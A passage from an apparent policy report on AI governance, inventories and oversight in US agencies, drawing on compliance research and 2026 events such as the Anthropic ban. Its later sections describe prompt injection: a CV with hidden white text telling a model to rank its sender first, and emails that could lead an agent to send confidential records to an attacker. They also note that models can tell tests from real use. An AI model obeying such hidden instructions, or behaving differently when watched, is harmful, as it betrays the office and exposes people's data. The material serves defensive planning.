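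The independent inspector general of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) reviewed two general chat assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes how clinical staff used them to draft medical notes and summarise patients' care. Of 135 prompts that staff shared with colleagues in one internal app, 79 were clinical.

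The department had not classed either assistant as high-impact, so neither got the safeguards. It did apply them to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes, although much of its work was similar to the assistants'. The department also classes the chatbot on its public website as high-impact, according to Air Force Times. The department's AI leaders compared the internal assistants to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat assistant writes new text that may end up in a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

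Veterans Affairs could complete every field for 90 high-impact uses and still have no safeguards for two tools that clinicians were using with patient information. Officials had already made the mistake of classifying the tools mainly by what they were built for rather than by how staff were using them.

The department also had little chance of noticing any harm. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none, but the system had no category for AI and no way to identify notes that a chat assistant had helped to write. The AI teams had barely coordinated with the department's patient safety centre, even though the centre had tried to contact them.

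The inspectors published an early warning in January 2026. The department then gave the centre a seat on an AI committee and began work on a reporting category for AI errors. It plans to finish guidance on clinical use by April 2027. This is the clearest case in which the programme led to better safety work, but it also required an inspection. OMB's memorandum gave the inspectors a standard to judge the department by, but it had also given a department leader an argument for doing less, namely that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

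The Small Business Administration's case shows that an inventory with no high-impact uses can be incomplete. In April the agency was among those that had identified none. In September its inspector general reported that it had left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers said that the pilot, which might flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent, was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI governance board had never met. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect AI uses from every part of the agency.

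These are only two inspections, and inspectors tend to look where they expect trouble, so other agencies may be doing better. The problems they found arose when someone decided what to list or how to classify it, so checking the completed entries more carefully would not have revealed them.

### Hiring tools and the people who check them

The next dispute will probably be about hiring. In August 2026, the federal personnel agency issued advice that keeps most hiring tools out of the high-impact class. FedScoop reported that the advice was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that had been applying the stricter rules to any use of AI in hiring. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions, but worried that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can heavily influence who gets a job and still avoid the safeguards.

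*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) sets stricter conditions than the headlines suggest. An official must read the application, reach an independent conclusion and justify it from the documents. Agencies should also check the AI's accuracy on samples. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, even though a person signs every decision. The memo includes model wording for the agency's written determination, with a space for the facts of its own procedure. The Justice Department's repeated sentence would not meet that standard, but enforcing the standard requires someone to read the determinations.

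The exemption therefore depends on having enough people to do the reading. In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). One official's remark doesn't show how common the problem is, but an agency can check its own case by comparing the time needed to read the applications with the time staff spent. Suppose our office receives 600 applications and a recruiter needs ten minutes to read each one properly, for a total of 100 hours. If the recruiters spent only 20 hours, they can't have reviewed every application independently, and under the memo's conditions the office should treat the tool as high-impact.

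## When have other compliance programmes changed what organisations can do?

Recruiters who sign off an AI's choices without reading the applications comply only symbolically, but their agency's records look the same as those of an agency where recruiters read every application. Compliance programmes in other fields have had this problem for decades. Governments have made factories write pollution plans, hospitals report on checklists and federal agencies list their computer systems. These programmes are old enough that researchers have measured some of their results.

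### Theories of compliance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations set up many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is doing their job.

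Decoupling can happen without anyone planning a deception. Suppose our invented statistical office requires clerks to review 2,000 uncertain occupation codes a month, but they have time for only 900. The figures are due on Friday, so the clerks approve the rest unread. The head of the survey needs the figures and doesn't ask whether every code was reviewed.

Lauren Edelman found that the law can encourage organisations to adopt compliance structures without showing that they work. In *Working Law* (2016), she describes how US employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures in response to anti-discrimination rules that did not specify what employers had to do. Judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Edelman thought the structures could still make a difference, since an equal opportunity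 officer may take the job seriously and change how the firm hires.

Michael Power described a similar problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's system for checking its work instead of the work itself, so organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit. The ISO auditor who passed our office without recoding any answers was doing this kind of audit.

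Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, are more hopeful about rules that require planning. Telling firms which equipment to use works badly when firms differ a lot, and telling them what result to achieve works badly when results are hard to measure. In those conditions, Coglianese and Lazer argue, it can be better to make each firm study its own risks and write a plan for dealing with them. A food factory, for example, has to work out where contamination could happen and how to control it at each point.

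This is planning-based regulation, and most AI governance rules are partly of this kind. One weakness, which Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, is that nobody can say exactly what "good management" is. The employers Edelman studied benefited from the same vagueness.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argue that a vague duty can also give the people responsible for it more influence. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries. Those in the United States and Germany tended to be senior and to take part in product decisions. Privacy officers had less influence in France and Spain, where regulators put more weight on registrations and other formalities. But this evidence comes from the officers' own accounts of their influence. Ari Waldman later interviewed engineers as well, and reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that little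 of the privacy officers' thinking had reached the people who designed the products.

These researchers would all expect a new rule to produce plans, offices and records. They disagree about whether anyone then works differently, which researchers can measure.

### Pollution plans

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the laws did not impose a target or method. If the plans were only for show, pollution should have fallen no faster in these states than elsewhere.

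*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those covered by the laws with those in other states. Both groups were exposed to the same national trends, so a larger improvement in the first group is evidence that the laws worked. The plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it creates less waste. According to accounts of the full results, the extra reduction was about 30% and faded after roughly six years. A likely reason for the fading is that plants found the cheap improvements when they first planned.

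Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* similarly found that, among plants owned by large listed companies between 1991 and 2001, those in states with mandatory planning and reporting did more to prevent pollution.

The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes and reports 80. If inspectors make it measure properly and it also cuts its releases to 90, the reported figure will rise by 10 tonnes even though pollution has fallen by 10. If nobody can check the figures, a plant can meet its goal by reporting less. Bennear's result on source reduction helps because it covers what plants did as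 well as how much they released, but plants reported their own source reduction too.

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme run by the chemical industry's trade association, did worse than the state laws. It requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community, according to Coglianese and Nash (2006). These duties closely resemble the tasks of AI governance. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. At the time, members faced no outside audit and little risk of expulsion, so a firm with a poor record could join to help its reputation. The state laws also covered plants that would not have volunteered.

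### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is, introduce themselves by name and count the sponges, among other things. Three studies of its introduction had quite different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals around the world, roughly half treated before the checklist was introduced and half after. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) makes the same comparison for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, nearly all of those that perform surgery in Ontario. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary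 Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist programme with the state's 44 others.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to adopt | Joined an international study | The province would publish each hospital's reported use | Volunteered |
| Help for staff | A local leader, feedback on weak points and a visit from the researchers | Written materials; nearly all hospitals ran some kind of programme, without a common standard | A joint programme across the state |
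| Evidence of use | Data on six safety steps for each patient | The hospitals' own reports | Completion of the programme |
| Patients who died | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after | 3.38% before, 2.84% after (other hospitals: 3.50%, then 3.71%) |

The Ontario result is unclear, though it is often described as showing no effect. At the old death rate, about 755 of the patients in the later period would have died. The new rate implies about 691 deaths, or 64 fewer in three months. This could easily be chance, since the study's margin of error runs from about 150 fewer deaths to about 23 more. The data rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

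According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, who led the development of the checklist, replied that the Ontario study might have included too few operations, the operations might not have been complex enough, and three months might have been too short. The point about complexity has some merit, because about 60% of the Ontario patients went home the same day and few such patients die. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients either, and longer study periods gave similar results.

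The eight-hospital study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. The South Carolina study had a comparison group, and deaths had followed the same trend in both groups before the programme. But the programme was voluntary, and the hospitals that finished it may also have been improving in other ways. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found mixed results.

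The most useful comparison for AI governance is between reported and actual use. From the summer of 2010, Ontario's hospitals as a group always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The eight-hospital study used a more demanding measure, the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps, which rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Deaths fell substantially in those eight hospitals even though they still missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients, while Ontario's hospitals saw no clear change despite reporting almost perfect compliance.

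Other studies suggest how both could be true. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the checklist form in 93% of patients' files at one hospital, but only 22% of the forms were complete. An Australian study it cites found that teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. In Colorado, hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) then used trained observers to watch 854 operations at ten of the state's hospitals, and found that compliance fell short.

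At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. Part of this difference probably reflects how sick the patients were, because a team trying to save a dying patient has less time to complete the checklist.

The study gives little evidence that compulsion explains Ontario's result. Some hospitals had adopted the checklist well before the province began publishing their compliance. Deaths did not fall further in those hospitals, as they should have if volunteers used the checklist better. The early adopters also had no standard team training, so a lack of support explains the result at least as well as a lack of enthusiasm.

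### Security spending in US hospitals

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) tracked the data security investments and breaches of 2,386 US healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. Organisations that invested before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one. Regulatory pressure made early investment less effective, which Kwon and Johnson took to mean that voluntary investments do more good than compulsory ones.

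This would count against compliance as a way to build capability, but a smaller average benefit does not make the law a mistake. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, each has a 10% chance of a breach this year. Thirty invest voluntarily and reduce their risk to 6%. A law then makes the other 70 buy the same equipment, but they use it badly and their risk falls only to 9%. The average benefit of investing drops from 4 percentage points to 1.9, but the expected number of breaches still falls from 8.8 to 8.1. The law would do harm only if it increased the volunteers' risk.

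Kwon and Johnson's earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), used data from 243 hospitals to examine which ones benefit from compliance. Compliance improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in mature ones. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports the same pattern and adds that organisations that keep and regularly update a security plan get far more from their spending. Kroll has an interest in that advice because it sells security services, but the advice fits Bennear's result on planning.

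The evidence is correlational, and the 2013 study relied on hospitals to judge their own compliance. It still suggests that even reluctant compliance is useful to hospitals with no security routine, because the rules give them their first one, but mostly adds forms for those that already have a good routine.

### Federal information security

The closest precedent for an AI inventory is the list of major information systems that US agencies must keep under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. The Act also requires agencies to assess risks, put controls in place and train staff. Each year an independent evaluator, usually the agency's inspector general, examines the programme.

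Progress has been slow. GAO reported in 2022 that inspectors general had rated the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective in fiscal year 2020, about 18 years after the law passed. The ratings measure maturity, and a programme that falls short of the standard can still be much better than it was in 2002. But the results suggest that requiring agencies to document and report every year does not by itself produce good security, even with outside evaluators.

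A compliance programme can find the right problems without fixing them, as happened at the federal personnel agency. In November 2014, its inspector general reported that the agency had no comprehensive inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. Eleven major systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and none of the agency's 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card. The inspector general recommended that the director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but the agency kept running them.

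Attackers had already entered the network with a contractor's stolen login details. They took Social Security numbers and other records of about 21.5 million people, most of whom had undergone background checks. They took some of the data before the November report, but auditors had been warning about the agency's security for years.

Requiring an identity card to log in might have stopped the attackers, because a stolen password would not have been enough, but a valid authorisation probably would not have, because it is mainly a signed judgement that a system's risks are acceptable. The audit's findings included both missing paperwork and this missing safeguard, so an agency that started with the easiest findings to close could have completed the paperwork before adding the safeguard.

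### What the paperwork costs

The burden objection is that programmes like these use money and skilled staff that would do more good elsewhere. The best evidence for it also comes from federal information security. In 2010, John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress that the department had spent $133 million in six years on security reports for about 150 major systems, or nearly $900,000 a system. The reports ran to 95,000 pages and described each system as it was on the day of the assessment.

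The department then began to scan its computers every few days for known weaknesses. It graded each office and showed local managers which fixes would improve the grade most. Between July 2008 and July 2009, the department's measure of risk on its main unclassified network fell by about 90%. This suggests the department could have bought much more security with the money it spent on reports if it had spent that money on scanning earlier.

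But the department had designed the score itself, and managers graded on a score will concentrate on whatever it counts. GAO found in 2011 that the scans covered only Windows computers, so other equipment could have been in poor condition without affecting anyone's grade. Grading also depends on knowing which office is responsible for each machine, which an inventory is supposed to record. The case against long descriptive reports is much stronger than the case against keeping an inventory.

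Showing that paperwork displaced safety work would require evidence that staff did less safety work, or that safety got worse, after the paperwork began. The Ontario data allow a rough version of this test. If the checklist had distracted surgical teams from more important precautions, complications should have risen, but the overall rate stayed almost the same (3.86% before and 3.82% after). Complications did rise among patients who went home the same day, with odds about two and a half times as high as before. This may not reflect a real increase, because Urbach and colleagues looked at many subgroups and identified complications from billing and hospital records. The overall result may also not apply to AI governance, since a checklist takes minutes and documenting an AI system can take weeks.

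The objection is strongest for organisations that already do good safety work. In the hospital security study, these were the organisations that gained nothing from compliance, so any hours they spent on it were wasted.

A statistical office can check whether forms are taking time from testing by counting its tests before and after the programme starts. If its specialists ran 24 model tests in the year before and 15 in the year after, the forms have probably displaced testing. The manager can then give the descriptive parts of the forms to someone else, such as the person who bought the tool. If the number rose from zero to six, the programme created safety work that nobody was doing before. To make this comparison, most organisations will need to record the first number before the programme starts.

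### Which conditions carry over to AI

Programmes tended to do better when someone other than the people under scrutiny measured the work. The eight-hospital study had a full-time data collector at each site, while Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports and Responsible Care on its members' promises. The pollution laws are a partial exception, since they seem to have worked even though plants reported their own releases. Outside measurement alone was not enough at the federal personnel agency, where inspectors had told the agency what was wrong.

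In some ways this condition is easier to meet for AI than for surgery. A hospital can't plant a mistake in a patient to see whether the team notices, but our office can plant 50 wrong codes in a clerk's queue. It can also rerun an old test overnight on thousands of answers. But the result stops being valid when a supplier changes the model, and some models can distinguish a test from real use, so an outside tester has to return regularly and observe real work as well as staged tests. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that planning-based regulation suits AI better than fixed rules, but they compare it to a leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it.

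Authority to stop the work also seems to matter. The best evidence comes from intensive care units in Michigan that adopted a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the programme had nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Over 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The programme also trained staff and gave them regular feedback on their infection rates, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the nurses' power to stop the procedure. When English units adopted a similar programme, infections fell too, but they were already falling in units that had not yet joined.

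Our office could withdraw its coding agent's access in seconds, but knowing when to do so is harder. A nurse can see that a doctor has not washed his hands, but a clerk looking at one plausible occupation code can't see that an update has made the model worse. The office should therefore set some triggers in advance. For example, it could stop the model if the share of answers sent to clerks falls from 20% to below 10%, or if clerks miss more than a quarter of the planted errors, and keep it stopped until its owner has found the reason. The person who applies the rule also needs protection from the manager who wants the figures on Friday. US agencies are already required to stop high-impact uses that lack safeguards, but Homeland Security's late update suggests that this requirement has little effect when nobody verifies compliance.

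Records helped most when the people doing the work used them. Surgical teams read the checklist aloud while they could still correct a mistake. State Department managers could look up which computers to repair that morning, which they had never been able to learn from 95,000 pages of reports. This condition may be the hardest to meet for AI, because a compliance team often maintains the inventory and the people who run the systems have little reason to open it.

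Our office could give its programmers a reason to use the inventory by adding information they need anyway, such as the contact for each supplier, the steps for switching a tool off and the known faults of each model version. It can check whether this works by looking at who opened the inventory last month. If only the compliance team did, the inventory will probably be out of date by the time of an emergency.

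The effect of compliance also depends on where an organisation starts. Compliance helped hospitals with immature data security protect their data but did little for mature ones, and the benefit of pollution planning appears to have faded within a few years. Most statistical offices are probably still at an early stage with AI, as the AIML4OS survey suggested. Their first inventory and first real test are likely to be worth the effort, even if a regulator has to force them. If an office already tests its models every month, its regulator would do better to accept the test results and ask for fewer forms.

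## Which parts of later AI security work can rest on these records?

With good records, an office can look up which of its tools run on a given model and who can switch them off. But most security tasks need skills as well as records. For example, staff can't tell from the records whether an attacker has already turned one of those tools against the office.

| Later task | Facts an office can record beforehand | Skills it still needs |
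|---|---|---|
| Remove a supplier | Every use of the supplier's models, including those inside other companies' products; the owners; a substitute for each | Moving the work to another model and testing the results |
| Replace weakened cryptography | The algorithm in each system, what it protects and who can change it | Deciding what to replace first, and changing a live system without breaking it |
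| Respond to a fault in a shared model | The model and version behind each tool, its access rights and the origin of the files it reads | Finding out whether anyone has exploited the fault |
| Govern an agent | Its purpose, owner and permitted actions | Noticing when it does something it shouldn't |

US agencies had to attempt the first two of these tasks in 2026.

### Removing a supplier

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

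The order was a social media post, and agencies interpreted it differently. NASA planned to phase Claude out over six months, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Department of Health and Human Services shut it off within hours. Nearly three weeks later, many agencies still had no formal guidance. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that some of their AI leaders did not know whether the ban covered contractors who used Claude only in their own work.

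HHS was probably able to act so fast because its staff used Claude through a single departmental service. But thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their work, and an HHS leader told The Hill that people lost chats and code. Days later, the department called the shutdown temporary and asked its divisions to find out which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them. With a good inventory, it could have looked up those dependencies before switching anything off.

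The public inventories gave only a partial list of places to search. On the day of the order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) used one of them to report that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was piloting Claude. FedScoop then read the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half of them, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. The Treasury may not have broken any rule, since OMB lets agencies report common coding tools on a checklist.

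A model can also be hidden behind several other suppliers. Veterans Affairs had a security tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through an Amazon cloud service. The department recorded all of this in its inventory entry, so a search for "Claude" would find the tool. If the entry had named only Andesite AI, the search would have missed it.

OPM updated its public inventory within days, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*. It removed Claude and added some products it had already been using but hadn't listed, such as Google Maps and the iPhone. It would be better to mark the use of Claude as retired than to delete the entry, because if somebody finds a security flaw in Claude next year, OPM will need to know what data it gave the model and when.

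Agencies may have relied on fuller, unpublished internal lists. But in the public accounts, the removals of Claude that went smoothly did so because a substitute was ready. The Treasury moved its engineers to tools from OpenAI and Google without trouble, although its public inventory didn't list Claude. The State Department had built StateChat, a chatbot with thousands of users, on several companies' models, so it could remove Claude and keep the rest. An inventory can record a substitute, but someone has to choose and test it first.

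Removing Anthropic's products was harder for the Pentagon, which has no duty to compile an AI inventory. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in March Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. A memo of 6 March gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove the products. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical work that had no alternative and came with a plan to reduce the risk. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September.

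Passing the order down took up much of that time. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, 49 days into the 180, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, day 98, giving them until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Some had heard earlier, but the others had 23 days to search. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude. A contractor that had already asked its suppliers about this could have copied most of the answer from its inventory.

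GAO reviewed how six federal agencies had searched for banned equipment, and its evidence included network scans and inventory searches. These methods work less well for finding AI models. A scan may detect a banned device because the device has to be connected somewhere, but customers can't see a model inside a supplier's service from their own network. Often only the supplier can confirm that the model is there.

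*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, according to the official Emil Michael, who also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A good inventory would probably have saved time, but the Pentagon had also built Claude deeply into its systems, so missing records explain at most part of why the removal took seven months.

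The ban did not last for civilian agencies. A federal judge, Rita Lin (2026), paused the president's directive on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. A week later, GSA (2026), the government's purchasing agency, restored Claude to its earlier status. In August, Lin struck down one of the two legal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Alder (2026) in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban in September, as Reuters (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*. In October, GSA signed a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off Claude, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

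An agency that had kept its old settings and test results could switch Claude back on and check that it still worked as before, but it would have to start again if it had deleted them.

### Replacing weakened cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message. Replacing it is a useful parallel to AI governance, because US agencies have had to keep an inventory of the cryptography they use for four years and now urgently need to use that inventory.

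In November 2022, OMB's memorandum M-23-02 told agencies to list the systems whose cryptography a future quantum computer could break, and to update the list every year. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined the inventories, funding assessments and plans of 24 large agencies. None of the agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices that GAO took from OMB's guidance. GAO attributes this partly to a lack of cryptography expertise, procedures for compiling the inventories and estimating costs, and plans for testing the replacements.

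The standard is strict, since an agency with a nearly complete inventory but no testing plan would fail it. The evidence is also more than a year old, because GAO issued a confidential version of the report in September 2025. But experts on a panel in May 2026 similarly said that many agencies could not identify with confidence the cryptography protecting their systems, according to FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

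So several years of compulsory inventories had not prepared these agencies to make the switch. One reason is that compiling the list takes specialists. An office can find most of its chat assistants by asking staff, but hardly anyone knows which algorithm encrypts the connection to the payroll system. AI inventories have the same problem with models built into purchased software.

In June 2026, OMB told agencies to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Agencies must migrate in phases and send OMB a plan, according to Kelley (2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

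On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers.

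The companies have not named the weak algorithms, so an agency can't yet search its inventory for them. It can search for every system that has not moved to the new standards, but only if the inventory is complete. It should also record which new algorithm each system moves to. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the two main US standards belong to the same mathematical family and that the backup for exchanging keys is unfinished. If a weakness were found in that family, the agency would have to search its inventory again for the systems that use it.

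An agency also has to decide which systems to change first. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have the means, so it matters how long the data must stay secret. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca says that data are at risk if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can break the old method

Suppose our invented statistical office needs three years to replace its present cryptography and attackers need ten to break it. Interviewers send in survey records that must stay secret for 60 years. Those records are already at risk, because 60 + 3 is more than 10. The office also sends the inflation rate to a ministry one day before publication. That connection can wait, since 0 + 3 is less than 10. If a discovery cuts the ten years to two, both connections are at risk.

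The office can take the first number from its records and estimate the second from earlier projects. The third depends on expert judgement, and experts disagree about it.

### A fault in a model that several tools share

Many tools can depend on one model, so they can all fail on the same day. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). Fable 5 returned about two and a half weeks later, but Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations the government had approved, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The models were only days old, so few organisations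 can have depended on them, but a similar order about an older model could have stopped far more tools.

A security fault is harder to handle than a shutdown because the tools still seem to work. Suppose a supplier announces that its model can follow instructions hidden in the files it reads, and that a fix will take two weeks. The model runs our office's chat assistant and coding agent. It also runs the recruitment tool, but only that tool's vendor knows this.

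| Question | With a usable inventory | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools run on the model? | After ten minutes: the assistant, the agent and possibly the recruitment tool, whose entry reads "unknown" | The security officer emails 800 people, and 300 have not replied by Thursday |
| Which one comes first? | The agent, because its entry shows that it can change production programs | The chat assistant, because most replies mention it |
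| Who can stop the agent? | Its owner, who withdraws its access by ten o'clock | Nobody is sure, because it works under the programmers' own accounts; it runs until Thursday evening |
| How does the work continue? | Programmers follow manual steps that they last tried in May | Programmers find that nobody remembers how to make one of the monthly repairs |
| Has anyone exploited the fault? | Nobody knows yet | Nobody knows yet |

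The recruitment tool also needs attention because it reads files from strangers. An applicant could add a line of white text to her CV instructing the model to rank her first. The security officer should treat "unknown" as "yes" until the vendor replies, and recruiters can read that week's applications themselves. Without an inventory, the officer might not think to ask the vendor. She can leave the occupation model running, since its inventory entry lists a different model.

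The inventory saves more than two days here, and a rough calculation shows what that is worth. Suppose the agent reads 60 files from outside the office each working day and one in 500 contains hidden instructions. The chance that at least one of *n* files does is:

chance = 1 − (499/500)^n

The agent reads about eight files between nine and ten on Tuesday, which gives a chance of 1.6%. By Thursday evening it has read 180, and the chance is 30%.

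But attackers may have known about the fault before the supplier did. If they started a month earlier, the agent had already read about 1,200 of these files. The chance that an attack took place is then 91% if the office stops the agent within an hour and 94% if it takes three days. A quick shutdown still prevents further damage, but it barely changes this chance. The office should assume that an attack took place and find out what it did.

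Somebody then has to compare every production program with the last version a programmer approved, search the agent's log for actions nobody asked for, and recalculate any figure that a changed program produced. The inventory can show where the programs and logs are, but spotting six altered lines among thousands also takes skill. A small office may need to hire a security firm for this, and it should sign the contract before an emergency.

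When a supplier changes a model without announcing any fault, the office has to do the same lookup and then test the new version. Suppose the office moves its occupation model to a newer release of the underlying text model. In October, the old version disagreed with the clerks on 87 of 1,500 answers. If the office kept all 1,500 answers and the clerks' codes, it can repeat the test in an evening. If it kept only the figure of 5.8%, the clerks have to code a new sample, and a higher rate could mean either that the model is worse or that the new answers are harder to code.

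The office should also compare errors by occupation, because the published number of, say, nurses could change noticeably even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

### Governing agents

An agent can gain new abilities between two inventory updates without anyone noticing a new AI use. In January, our coding agent can read and edit the office's programs. In March, a programmer connects it to his email so it can read error reports. In July, another programmer gives it a copy of the survey database for testing.

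Although each change seems reasonable on its own, together they let the agent read confidential records, expose it to text from strangers and give it a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because instructions hidden in a single email could make an agent send the records to an attacker.

An annual inventory entry will usually be wrong about such an agent. If changes come at random, and *n* is the average number of changes between updates, the entry is correct for this share of the time:

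share = (1 − e^(−n)) / n

With six changes and one update a year, *n* is 6 and the entry is correct about 17% of the time. Monthly updates raise this to 79%. The office would do better to export the agent's permissions every night from the software that controls them. Staff would then maintain only the agent's purpose, owner and limits, and the inventory would link to the current permissions.

The permissions may still not fully describe an agent's authority. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, point out that this authority is often scattered across prompts, program code, configuration and logs. They want developers to connect these so that a reader can tell who authorised an action, whether a person had to approve it, which tool carried it out and what data the agent could reach.

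Lo and colleagues test a programming language that makes these connections and checks each action before it runs. They ran 1,225 trials with seven language models. In one of the language's two modes, agents completed as many tasks as they did with the best alternative, so strict checks don't have to make an agent less useful. But the trials covered only seven business tasks, and the checks don't protect against an approved tool that is malicious.

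For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, each from a different federal, state or municipal agency. At these agencies, well-established oversight generally existed only where a law required it, which gives some support to compulsory programmes. The data protection and security units could veto a project.

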